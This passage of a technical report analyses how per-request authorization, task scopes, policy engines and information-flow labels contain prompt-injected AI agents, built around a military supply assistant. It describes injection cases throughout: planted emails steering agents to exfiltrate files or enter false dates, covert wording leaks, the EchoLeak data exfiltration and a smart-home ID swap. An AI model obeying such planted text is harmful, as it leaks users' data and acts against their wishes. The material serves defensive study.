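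Their definition of ABAC refers to the subject, resource, operation and environment, but not to the task. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond OAuth* why a general limit is not enough. A company may cap an agent's payments at $500, but if the user asks for a $100 payment, the agent should not be able to pay $499. An ABAC policy can treat the task as another attribute if the PDP gets it from a reliable source.

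### Which attributes to rely on

| Attribute | Where the PDP gets it | Can the model falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's unit and rights | The identity system and the signed token | No |
| The order's unit and status | The supply database | Only with a tool that changes those fields |
| The file's sensitivity | A tag in the file store | Only with a tool that edits tags |
| Whether a recipient belongs to the department | The department's directory | Only with a tool that adds entries |
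| The recipient, order number or date | The arguments of the call | The model chooses them, but the call acts on the same values |
| The purpose, the urgency, or a claim that someone has approved | Text that the model wrote | Yes |

If the model enters the attacker's address as the recipient, the PDP checks the address the email would go to, provided the gateway and the mail system interpret it the same way. The attacker can falsify the purpose without changing what the call does.

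A claimed role is just as unreliable. When Uppala gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no guidance about which tools it could use, the model chose a forbidden tool in 96% of the tasks that included a claim of higher authority. Such claims don't affect Uppala's proxy because it takes the agent's role from a signed token.

### Three layers of rules

The supply unit could write its rules in three layers. A call must pass all three, and each layer denies anything it does not explicitly allow.

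```
LAYER 1: the officer's own rights
  allow read_mail, send_mail   if the mailbox is the officer's
  allow search_files           if the file belongs to the officer's unit
  allow query_parts
  allow update_delivery        if the order belongs to the officer's unit

LAYER 2: data sensitivity and recipient
  deny everything              if a security alert covers the officer
                               or the assistant
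  allow search_files           if the file's tag is "general"
  allow send_mail              if all recipients are in the directory
  allow send_mail              if any recipient is not in the directory,
                               once the officer approves the message
  allow read_mail, query_parts, update_delivery

LAYER 3: the task "update delivery dates"
  allow read_mail              if the sender is a registered supplier
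  allow query_parts            for the unit's open orders
  allow update_delivery        if the order is open and the new date
                               falls within the next year
```

The permitted set consists of the calls that all three layers allow. `delete_record` appears in none of the layers, so the PDP denies it without a rule against it.

Layer 2 keeps the readiness file, which is tagged "restricted", out of the assistant's prompt. The text of an outgoing email has no tag, so the rules for `send_mail` depend only on the recipient unless the system also tracks where the text came from.

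Layer 3 leaves out `search_files` and `send_mail`, the two tools an attacker needs to steal the readiness file through the planted email. If the officer later asks the assistant to find a file and send it to headquarters, that task needs both tools, so the unit has to rely on layer 2.

### One call, attribute by attribute

Suppose the model calls `update_delivery` for order 4471 with the date 18 December 2026. The PDP evaluates it as follows:

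| Attribute | Value | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The officer, through the delivery assistant | Signed token | Layer 1 applies the officer's rights |
| Task | Update delivery dates | Task record at the gateway | Selects the rules in layer 3 |
| Action | `update_delivery` | The call | All three layers have a rule for it |
| Order's unit | The officer's unit | Supply database | Meets the condition in layer 1 |
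| Security alert | None | Monitoring system | The denial in layer 2 does not apply |
| Order's status | Open | Supply database | Meets a condition in layer 3 |
| New date | 18 December 2026 | Argument | Within the next year, as layer 3 requires |

The PDP allows the call. If order 4471 belonged to another unit, the call would fail in layer 1, whatever the other values were. The rules can check that the date is plausible but not that it is correct.

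### Where the task scope comes from

The simplest way to get task scopes is to write one for each regular job. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested fixed scopes on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each scenario, a small language model read text containing an injected instruction and chose its next call. The test software then submitted that same call under four kinds of authorization, so random variation in the model could not affect the comparison, and restored the data each time. One authorization was a broad token, and the other three limited the action and resource to the task.

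Across five models, 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions were outside the task. The broad token let 1,649 of those calls run, while the scoped versions let none of them run and blocked no permitted requests. The rate of harmful calls under the broad token ranged from 8.9% to 37.8%, depending on the model.

The result of zero harmful calls is nearly true by definition, because Hagverdiyev counts a call as harmful only if it falls outside the scope, and the scoped versions refuse exactly those calls. The experiment shows how often these models needed the check and that the check worked, but not whether someone writing a scope for a real job would choose the right limits. Binding the token to a private key, or moving the decision to a separate policy engine, did not reduce harmful calls further.

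Hagverdiyev also ran a small test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad authorization and none of 24 with scoped authorization. The agent completed the user's task in only five of the broad runs and six of the scoped runs, so the test provides little evidence about how scoping affects useful work.

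A fixed scope suits the delivery dates, which the officer updates in much the same way every week. For less regular work, the officer could choose from a list of tasks when starting the assistant. The interface would save the choice at the gateway, where the model can't edit it. This is still simple, but a busy officer may get used to choosing the broadest entry because it never blocks their work.

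Otherwise, software has to derive the scope from the officer's request. SP 800-162 does not cover in detail how to translate natural-language policy into machine rules, and recent systems mostly use a language model to do it. If the model derives the scope before the assistant opens any email, the planted text cannot influence the scope, unless the officer pastes a supplier's email into the request. The model can still make mistakes without an attacker's help.

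### Rules that are too wide

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a gateway that turns each request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate contains:

- a hash of the request, and the identities of the user and the application;
- the permitted kinds of action, such as read, summarize, create, update, delete or export;
- limits on the resources and on the effects of a call;
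- a confidence score and an expiry time.

Only the authenticated user's message can authorize anything. Attachments, web pages and tool results can inform the agent's plan, but they can't affect the certificate. The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then checks the arguments and expected effect of each call. It can deny the call, ask for clarification, save a draft, calculate the effect first, ask for confirmation, or execute. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the gateway first issues a certificate for the search. It issues a separate certificate for the deletion after the user chooses a record.

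A certificate can only narrow the organisation's standing policy, so even a bad one gives the agent no new rights, but it may allow much more than the user asked for. Zhu and Wang gave three models 55 requests each and compared the resulting certificates with their own reference versions. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but set the right resource limits in only 18% to 58%. Such a model would probably recognise that the officer wants to update something, but might well fail to restrict the updates to the unit's open orders.

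The same weakness appeared when the models both wrote the certificates and planned the calls. Each of the three models attempted 34 synthetic tasks three times. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond what the user had asked for. Of these, 24 had too large an amount and 16 involved deceptive tool descriptions.

None of the 40 drafts took effect, but the certificates may have contributed little to that. The gateway runs on OpenPort, a system that saves risky changes as drafts for review. In a separate test with scripted calls, OpenPort prevented every unsafe execution even without certificates.

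In 108 trials with harmless requests, the agent never finished a task without review under the policy, and it produced a reviewable draft in only 36. Another 67 trials failed because the model's call was malformed, so the result reflects the models' abilities as well as the policy.

Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials with stricter checks on the limits. The share of attack or ambiguous trials with an unsafe draft fell from 20.2% to zero, but the share of harmless trials with a usable draft also fell, from 33.3% to 13.9%.

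### Rules that are too narrow

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, uses more exact rules. It checks the amount and recipient of a payment as well as the tool, even when nobody knows the amount in advance.

In their example, the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles the task in these steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it. The agent can't alter the text without invalidating the signature.
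2. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has no access to outside data, so nobody can plant instructions for it there.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program everything that determines the transfer. The result is an "NL slice" (NL stands for natural language), a formula for the call that Chase should expect. It requires a balance over $1,000, Citi as the recipient, and an amount equal to the balance divided by four.
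4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent requests the transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks the condition and calculates $300. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to proceed.

The language model runs once for each task at each server, and every later check is deterministic. The average model cost was between $0.002 and $0.038 per task.

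To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into 100 tasks and constructed 634 calls that deviated from those tasks by changing an argument, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. These calls test the checker thoroughly, but the researchers issued them directly, so the result does not measure the attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

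PAuth allowed 71 of the 100 tasks to run without user approval when they kept their original wording. The other 29 left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere, so the user had to approve at least one call in each. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without user approval. For an office assistant, 71 seems the more realistic figure, since people rarely write requests in full detail.

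The officer's task would be harder still, because a language model has to find each new date in the prose of a supplier's email. PAuth represents any value extracted this way with a placeholder that matches nothing, so the officer would have to approve every call to `update_delivery`. The assistant could instead read the emails first and rewrite the task to include all the dates for the officer to sign. But it would already have read the planted email by then, and the officer would have to notice any false entry. PAuth is much better suited to payments and other work where the values come from the request or from a server's structured data.

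Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will nearly always block a legitimate call rather than permit a harmful one, because a harmful call would have to match the mistaken formula by coincidence. This is convincing for a wrong account number, but less so if the model leaves out a condition, such as the minimum balance, because the formula would then allow payments the user had ruled out. The researchers found no such errors when two of them inspected the formulas for all 100 tasks, but they note that the tasks were favourable, with mostly unambiguous descriptions.

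### Changing the rules during a task

Some requests don't contain enough information to set the policy's scope at the start. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs permission to find that email. But one task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent then needs permission to read more email and to post. The policy has to expand because of text in an email, and an attacker would try to expand it the same way.

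Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a fixed recipient. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need updating, without seeing the result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

A program called an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the permitted set under the current policy P, and P′ is the proposed policy, the update is a narrowing when

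A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the agent's access. It treats any other update as an expansion and requires approval, so a model that has followed planted instructions cannot give the agent more access unnoticed.

In the officer's case, `query_parts` might return seven open orders, and Progent could immediately restrict `update_delivery` to those seven. If the planted email then led the model to propose adding `send_mail`, the solver would detect that the change expands the set of allowed calls.

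With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Task completion remained about the same on both.

In these runs, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not how much protection the solver adds. On AgentDojo, a policy written from the request alone and never updated reduced attack success to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

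The researchers also planted text aimed at the policy writer, such as instructions to allow all tools. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even though every expansion was still approved automatically. This is encouraging, but a later attacker may find more effective wording.

The results are less informative about theft of the readiness file. For AgentDojo, the researchers added a general rule that always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model-written policy would keep an agent from reading too much. They also excluded two attacks that tried to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel over another, because they do not claim that Progent stops attacks that use only the access the task needs.

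*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and because adversarial tool results may lead the update step to relax them. The solver addresses the second criticism only if whoever approves expansions can recognise a bad one. It can't address the first, because it compares a new policy with the old one, not with what the user wanted. If the first policy allows `send_mail` to any recipient, a policy that allows it only to the attacker is narrower, so Progent applies it without requesting approval. The attacker gains no new access, but the officer can no longer email anyone else.

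### Missing tags, conflicting rules and changes

Layer 2 allows `search_files` only for files tagged "general", so the PDP refuses an untagged copy of the readiness file. If the rule denied only files tagged "restricted", the PDP would allow the untagged copy. The first rule is safer, but it will also block many harmless files until someone tags them, and a unit with years of untagged files may be tempted to switch to the second.

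A wrong tag is more dangerous than a missing one because the PDP will treat it as correct. Hu and colleagues suggest recording details about each attribute, such as who assigned its value, how recent the value is and how often someone checks it. A rule could then deny access to a file whose tag is several years old. They also describe signing a resource's attributes cryptographically, which would reveal a later change to the tag but not a mistake by the person who first assigned it. According to MeriTalk, NIST has since published SP 800-205, separate guidance on preparing, securing and managing attributes.

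Rules can also conflict. During a security alert, one rule in layer 2 denies everything while another allows `query_parts`. The unit needs to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and for an agent it should be the denial. Progent checks its "forbid" rules first for this reason. Millstone and colleagues always choose the most restrictive result among the matching rules, and prove that the order of matching doesn't affect the result.

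When policy layers conflict, Progent puts an organisation's general policy before the task policy, which applies only to calls that the general policy neither allows nor forbids. A general rule that allows `search_files` would therefore override a task policy that leaves it out. Requiring every layer to allow the call is safer for the officer's assistant.

Analysis tools for the policy language Cedar can help find mistakes in the rules by detecting conflicts, rules that have no effect and policies that deny everything. As Millstone and colleagues point out, such tools can't determine whether the rules express what the organisation intended.

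When the PDP denies a call, it must also decide how much to tell the agent. Progent returns the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments, which helps an agent that hasn't been hijacked finish its task. Millstone and colleagues designed a boundary that returns only a general failure, so that a hijacked agent learns less about the policy. A reasonable compromise would be to explain that a date is malformed but not why the PDP refused a file.

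Who can approve a change should depend on the layer. The officer can add a tool to today's task, because layer 3 only narrows what the other layers allow. Whoever is responsible for the data should approve changes to layer 2, and the administrators who grant the officer's rights should approve changes to those rights. If the assistant requests `search_files` halfway through the delivery updates, the officer can agree, but the readiness file will still be unavailable until its owner changes the rule or the tag.

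## Which injected instructions per-request authorization stops

The planted email can change which call the assistant makes, but it does not change the officer's identity or rights, or the assistant's signed token. None of the three layers of rules depends on why the model made the call.

Enforcement therefore confines a hijacked agent to the permitted set. Call this set A. Let H(c) be the harm that call c would do, and P(c) the probability that the model makes that call after reading the planted text. The expected harm from the agent's next call is then

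Σ P(c) H(c), summed over the calls in A

and the worst possible harm is the largest H(c) in A. The attacker's text works on P. Training a model to ignore planted instructions also works on P and may make a harmful call very unlikely, but the worst case stays the same. Only the rules change A. Once they exclude a call, its harm disappears from both figures, even if the model follows every instruction in the email.

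Per-request authorization therefore protects better when the set of permitted calls is smaller. The number of tools is a poor measure of that set's size, since an agent with only `run_sql` may be able to do more damage than one with six narrow tools. David C suggests treating the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. With a PEP in place, the attacker can use those tools only as the rules allow. The unit can ask whether it would let a stranger make any call the rules permit.

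The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), to which agencies from five countries contributed, describes an agent that is permitted to do too much. An organisation lets a patching agent write anywhere in the file system. An insider without special privileges asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In another scenario, an attacker misuses a procurement agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. Anyone investigating the planted email would have the same difficulty because the logs would name the officer and the assistant.

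### Six goals for the planted email

Suppose the author of the planted email has one of these goals:

- (a) read a file that belongs to another unit;
- (b) send the readiness file to an unknown address;
- (c) send the readiness file to an approved supplier;
- (d) delete an order record;
- (e) enter a false delivery date for an open order;
- (f) put a false statement in the summary that the officer reads at the end.

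The strict version of layer 2 keeps the readiness file out of the prompt, so it would stop both ways of sending the file. To separate the layers' effects, suppose the unit has relaxed layer 2. The assistant may now read the readiness file, because it helps with the monthly report, and the directory now includes approved suppliers, so routine mail to them needs no approval. A busy unit might well ask for both changes.

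| Goal | Shared service account | Officer's rights | Adding data and recipient attributes | Adding task scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read another unit's file | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| (b) Send the readiness file to an unknown address | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped |
| (c) Send the readiness file to an approved supplier | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
| (d) Delete a record | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
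| (e) Enter a false delivery date | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| (f) Put a false statement in the summary | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The shared account stops nothing because it has full rights to the mailbox, the file store and the database. The officer's own rights exclude other units' files and all deletions. The PDP uses the recipient's attributes to hold a message to an unknown address, and the table counts this as stopped, assuming the officer reads and refuses the message. A message to a supplier in the directory passes the same check. The scope of the delivery task stops that message because it includes neither `search_files` nor `send_mail`.

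That protection ends with the delivery task, and in a task that needs both tools the supplier becomes a possible recipient again.

These six goals were chosen because the policies treat them differently, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of real injections a policy would stop. Stopping four of the six does not mean that a policy would stop two thirds of real injections.

### The false date and the false summary

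Suppose the unit has seven open orders. Layer 3 accepts any date within the next year, so `update_delivery` has 7 × 365 = 2,555 permitted calls, and at most seven of them are correct. The unit could limit each change to 30 days in either direction. That would cut the number to 427, but the PDP would then refuse a genuine two-month delay.

A rule that barred the assistant from using anything it had read in an email would stop the false date, but it would also stop the task. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) makes this point about open-ended tasks in general, where the arguments of a legitimate call often come from material the agent reads while working. The paper proposes a principle it calls authority non-escalation. Text that an agent reads may supply objects, identifiers and facts for the existing task, but it may not add operations, targets, recipients or effects that the user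 did not authorize. This principle is sensible, and it forbids the email to an unknown address. But it permits the false delivery date, because a delivery date is a fact that a supplier's email may supply.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need an injection. A supplier who wants the unit to have the wrong date can state it in an ordinary email, and an officer working by hand would probably enter it. With an injection, one supplier's email can also lead the assistant to change the dates on another supplier's orders. A PDP could refuse such a change if it could establish which email each date came from, but none of the three layers records this.

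The false summary never reaches the PEP, because the final message is not a tool call. The summary can also hide a false date, for instance if it includes a claim that every entry matches the suppliers' emails. The runtime could reduce this risk by displaying its own list of the calls that ran, with their arguments, beside the model's summary. The officer would then at least have the actual order number and date to check.

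### The same ladder with real models

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested a similar series of policies on 13 tasks with 12 tools. Their software scored each attack by its effect on the test environment, whether or not any defence had reacted. They first collected 33 attack variants that would work with no defence in place, and counted how many each monitor would allow. They then ran two small open-weight models through the tasks, with 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence.

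| Check outside the model | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attack succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attack succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Limits tied to the task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

The limits in the last row also restrict where confidential data may go, so they go somewhat beyond a task scope. With these limits in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes. The planted text hijacked the models about as often as before, but the monitor refused the resulting calls, which is good evidence for the permitted-set argument.

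A list of allowed tools did much less, probably because so many attacks use a tool that the task needs. The simple and hardened argument checks had nearly equal results with real models, which did not vary how they wrote the arguments. In a simulation where the attacker did vary them, over up to 25 attempts, the simple checks failed in 84.6% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 30.8%. The attacker's tricks included adding an extra address to a list of recipients and using an address that resembles an approved one. Layer 2 therefore has to check every recipient of an email and compare each complete address with the directory.

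Every attack that got past the task-bound monitor came from one task, in which the planted text led the model to write a falsehood in a report it had permission to write. The scoring counted a falsehood only if the model used the attacker's exact phrase, so the true rate may be higher. This is the same kind of harm as the false date, and Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further argument checks cannot reduce it.

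In a simulation where the model obeys every planted instruction, 23.1% of attacks on the task-bound monitor succeeded, but the average harm was rated at only 0.69 out of 10, compared with 10 when there was no defence. These ratings depend on the tool used, so writing a file scores 3 whatever the file contains. If a false report were as serious as changing an industrial control setting, which scores 9, the average harm would be about 2.1. The task was a report on pressure, where a false reading could be very serious.

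The simulation also gives an idea of how much gaps in the policy increase harm. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average harm under the task-bound monitor rose from 0.69 to 1.62. At 60%, it was 3.21. The exact figures depend on the simulated tasks, but they illustrate that a permitted set includes any action the rule writer forgot to exclude.

Defences applied to the model had mixed results. A warning in the prompt reduced how often the larger model proposed the attacker's call from 86% to 55%, but barely affected the smaller model. Marking the untrusted text and adding a detector reduced the larger model's rate to zero, which is better than the task-bound monitor achieved, but the smaller model still proposed the call in 12% of episodes. The attacks also did not adapt to the detector. *AIRGuard* (2026) compared putting a policy in the prompt with enforcing the same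 policy outside the model. Putting it in the prompt lowered the attack success rate from 22% to 17%, and enforcing it outside the model lowered the rate to 4%. Enforcement also reduced the study's measure of useful work from 86% to 75%.

### Allowed calls that do harm together

Stealing the readiness file takes two calls, and even if a PDP finds each call acceptable, the sequence may not be. No one can review all the sequences in advance, because |A| permitted calls allow |A|ⁿ sequences of n calls. With 20 permitted calls, there are 3.2 million sequences of five.

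Sometimes the order of tool calls causes the harm. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes one tool that queries a database and another that updates a project on GitHub, an outside service. Its policy allows either tool alone but blocks the update after the query, because database records could then flow to GitHub. *ChainCaps* (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a related failure, in which allowed calls transform, mix or rewrite a restricted value until it reaches somewhere it should not. For example, an email could paraphrase the readiness file.

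Changes that are routine individually can also cause harm together. If the planted email leads the assistant to postpone all seven open orders by eleven months, every call satisfies layer 3, but the unit may cancel an exercise because it expects no spare parts. A limit on the number of orders changed in one task would help, although it could also block legitimate changes if a port strike delayed all seven orders at once. Surapani and colleagues call such limits "aggregation bounds" and count them among the two main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents.

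*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites an experiment on how readily models comply with harmful sequences of prompts. Each prompt had a harmfulness of less than 2%, but the complete sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. The experiment didn't measure what a PEP would allow, but it suggests that a model that refuses an openly harmful request may still carry it out in small steps.

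Per-request authorization can catch some violations that appear in a task's history, because the PDP can consider earlier calls when it decides on the current one, as in NIST's contextual algorithm, if it has stored the right history. Other violations don't appear in the history of any single task. Suppose the planted email tells the assistant to write "Please confirm the delivery date" to a supplier if the unit is ready to deploy, and "Kindly confirm the delivery date" if it isn't. Either message is harmless in itself and contains nothing from the readiness file, yet its first word tells the supplier whether the unit is ready. Finding the leak requires comparing what the assistant wrote with what it would have written if the file had been different.

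Computer scientists call a rule about such comparisons a hyperproperty, because it constrains a set of runs instead of a single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor that examines each run separately and never flags a compliant run cannot detect any violations in one class of these violations. A stricter monitor, which did flag some compliant runs, could prevent this leak by refusing all mail to suppliers once the readiness file was in the prompt, but it would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

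### EchoLeak and the route through the answer

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production use. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, and its answer included a reference to remote content whose address contained the confidential data. The employee's software loaded that content automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

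Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so a check on the employee's rights would have allowed every file. The data then left when the answer was displayed, which involved no tool call for a PEP to refuse. Removing a tool like `send_mail` would not have helped either, because Copilot could not send email on its own. Letting Copilot retrieve fewer files would have reduced the loss but made Copilot less useful for answering questions.

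For the supply officer's assistant, the program that displays the summary is therefore one of the ways data can leave, so it belongs in the inventory. The program should not load any remote content. A list of approved addresses did not stop EchoLeak, because the request went through a Microsoft service on the list.

### Whether zero trust fits the problem

Some researchers think zero trust checks the wrong thing here. Li and colleagues write that the defender's tools check "identity, but not intent", and that the usual focus on who is asking, and in what context, is necessary but insufficient. Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent records. The agent's credential also permits bulk exports, because other jobs need them. If a malicious document leads the model to propose an export, the credential alone gives no reason to refuse it.

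Surapani and colleagues explain the gap with two graphs, one showing who holds authority and who delegated it to whom, and the other showing where content came from and where it can flow. An injection succeeds when the agent uses the user's authority from the first graph to act on text from an untrusted part of the second. The officer's rights and the assistant's token both belong to the first graph, so a PDP that relies only on them lacks the information in the second.

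David C, who calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, takes the opposing view that authorization only has to limit the damage from an injection, not detect it. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, gives similar advice to companies whose agents read customer emails: "Assume the model has been fooled, and design the controls around that." After running test tickets, Stevens would let the agent's replies without customer data go out with an employee's approval, but would keep replies with account data as drafts for an employee to send.

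The critics are right that a check on identity and rights cannot recognise an injected call. Selling zero trust as a way to prevent prompt injection overstates what it can do, and NIST acknowledges in its passage on stolen credentials that an attacker may reach whatever the account can. But the objection is much weaker against zero trust as a means of containment, and the critics' own remedies are forms of containment. The behaviour profiles of Li and colleagues and the certificates of Zhu and Wang both add information about the task to the decision, and attribute-based rules can include that information. According to Breaking Defense, Cossa says the intelligence community now defines zero trust as identity plus "policy enforcements of fine-grain attributes", which allows such rules. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a task rule counts as zero trust, which matters less than whether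 the unit has written one.

It is harder to judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Updating delivery dates might qualify, since someone can correct a wrong date if they notice it in time. Handling all of the officer's mail and files probably would not, because the assistant's permitted set has to cover every errand the officer might give it.

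David C also passes on a suggestion from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose information it processes, which resembles Hardy's fix. A strict version would also stop the delivery updates, because suppliers have no rights in the supply database. The unit could instead give each supplier a narrow right to propose dates for its own orders. A planted email could then falsify only the dates that its sender could already have lied about. To enforce this, the system would have to track whose text the model had read before each call.

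## Tracking where data came from across several calls

None of the three layers of rules records what the assistant has read. The PEP therefore cannot distinguish an email that gives a supplier the depot's opening hours from one that summarizes the readiness file, provided both go to an address in the directory. If the PEP had a record of which data could have influenced each email, it could allow the first and refuse the second.

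Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, tracks where data came from. The software attaches a provenance label to each piece of data and keeps the label whenever it copies, combines or rewrites the data.

### Confidentiality and integrity labels

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an untrusted person could have written it. When software combines several inputs, the result is as sensitive as the most sensitive input and only as trusted as the least trusted one.

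The simplest labels are public or secret, and trusted or untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe finer labels that list people. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, and W(x) is the set who could have written it, then for any z made from x and y

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

Suppose suppliers A and B each send a quotation that only the sender and the unit may read. If the assistant writes a comparison of the two, only the unit may read it, and its contents could come from either supplier. The assistant can't send the comparison to A, because it contains B's prices.

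Since nobody can reliably determine which parts of a prompt affected a language model's output, the cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of the whole prompt. A paraphrase then keeps its source's restrictions, so the sentence about too few working trucks is as restricted as the readiness file, even if it copies no phrase from the file.

The PEP can use these labels to enforce two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call only if no untrusted text could have influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows a message only if every recipient may read the data that went into it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires the trusted-action rule for calls that change something, but lets an outgoing message pass if it meets either rule. The officer can therefore send restricted data to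 an outsider on purpose, as long as the assistant hasn't read any untrusted text first.

### The reply to the supplier, call by call

Suppose the officer now asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question using the unit's files. The task scope has to include `read_mail`, `search_files` and `send_mail`. Layer 2 is still relaxed, so it allows access to the readiness file and mail to approved suppliers. In the email, the supplier asks when the depot accepts deliveries, but the email also contains hidden instructions to add the contents of the readiness file to the reply. This is goal (c), and every call it needs now passes all three layers.

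A PEP that tracks labels would keep one for the whole prompt and update it after each result:

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The officer makes the request | Anyone may read it; trusted | Anyone; trusted |
| `read_mail` returns the supplier's email | Unit and supplier; untrusted | Unit and supplier; untrusted |
| `search_files` returns the depot's opening hours | Anyone; trusted | Unit and supplier; untrusted |
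| `search_files` returns the readiness file | Unit only; trusted | Unit only; untrusted |
| The model calls `send_mail` to the supplier | Unit only; untrusted | The PEP refuses the call |

The call fails both rules because untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send the email, and the supplier is not allowed to read the email's contents. If the assistant had not fetched the readiness file, the prompt's label would still list the supplier as a permitted reader, so the permitted-flow rule would allow the reply even though the prompt contains a stranger's text.

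The label also closes the "Please" and "Kindly" leak, but the assistant can't even thank the supplier until the runtime starts a new prompt.

A gateway can track this label without changing the model, because tool results pass through it. It also needs information on when a new prompt begins and whether the runtime has carried over old text. Zhu and Wang treat the assistant's earlier output and long-term memory as untrusted channels, which is sensible because either could contain part of an old email.

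A single label for the whole prompt is too strict for the original task. Once `read_mail` returns, the whole prompt is labeled untrusted, so the trusted-action rule blocks every call to `update_delivery`. The more elaborate designs are meant to keep a label from spreading to the whole prompt.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. It builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a separate one reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

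1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no tool results, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
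5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

For the reply to the supplier, the program might be:

```python
email = read_mail(sender="supplier")
topic = quarantined_model("What does the sender ask about?", email)
files = search_files(topic)
reply = quarantined_model("Answer the question", email, files)
send_mail(to="supplier", body=reply)
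```

The planted email can't change the five lines of this program, but it can make the quarantined model return "readiness" as the topic, so that `files` contains the readiness file. The variable `reply` then inherits that file's label, and the policy on `send_mail` blocks the call. If the officer had named the topic in the request, the email could not have affected the search.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of this protection control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs but can't create a new one. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tools are trustworthy. Protecting the data inside the calls depends on the labels and on someone writing suitable policies.

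*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) shows why the policies matter with an attack on a smart home. The owner asked a CaMeL agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The agent's program was correct, but text planted in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, and the agent let the attacker in. A policy requiring a trusted source for the ID would have prevented this, but it would also have refused the owner's legitimate request.

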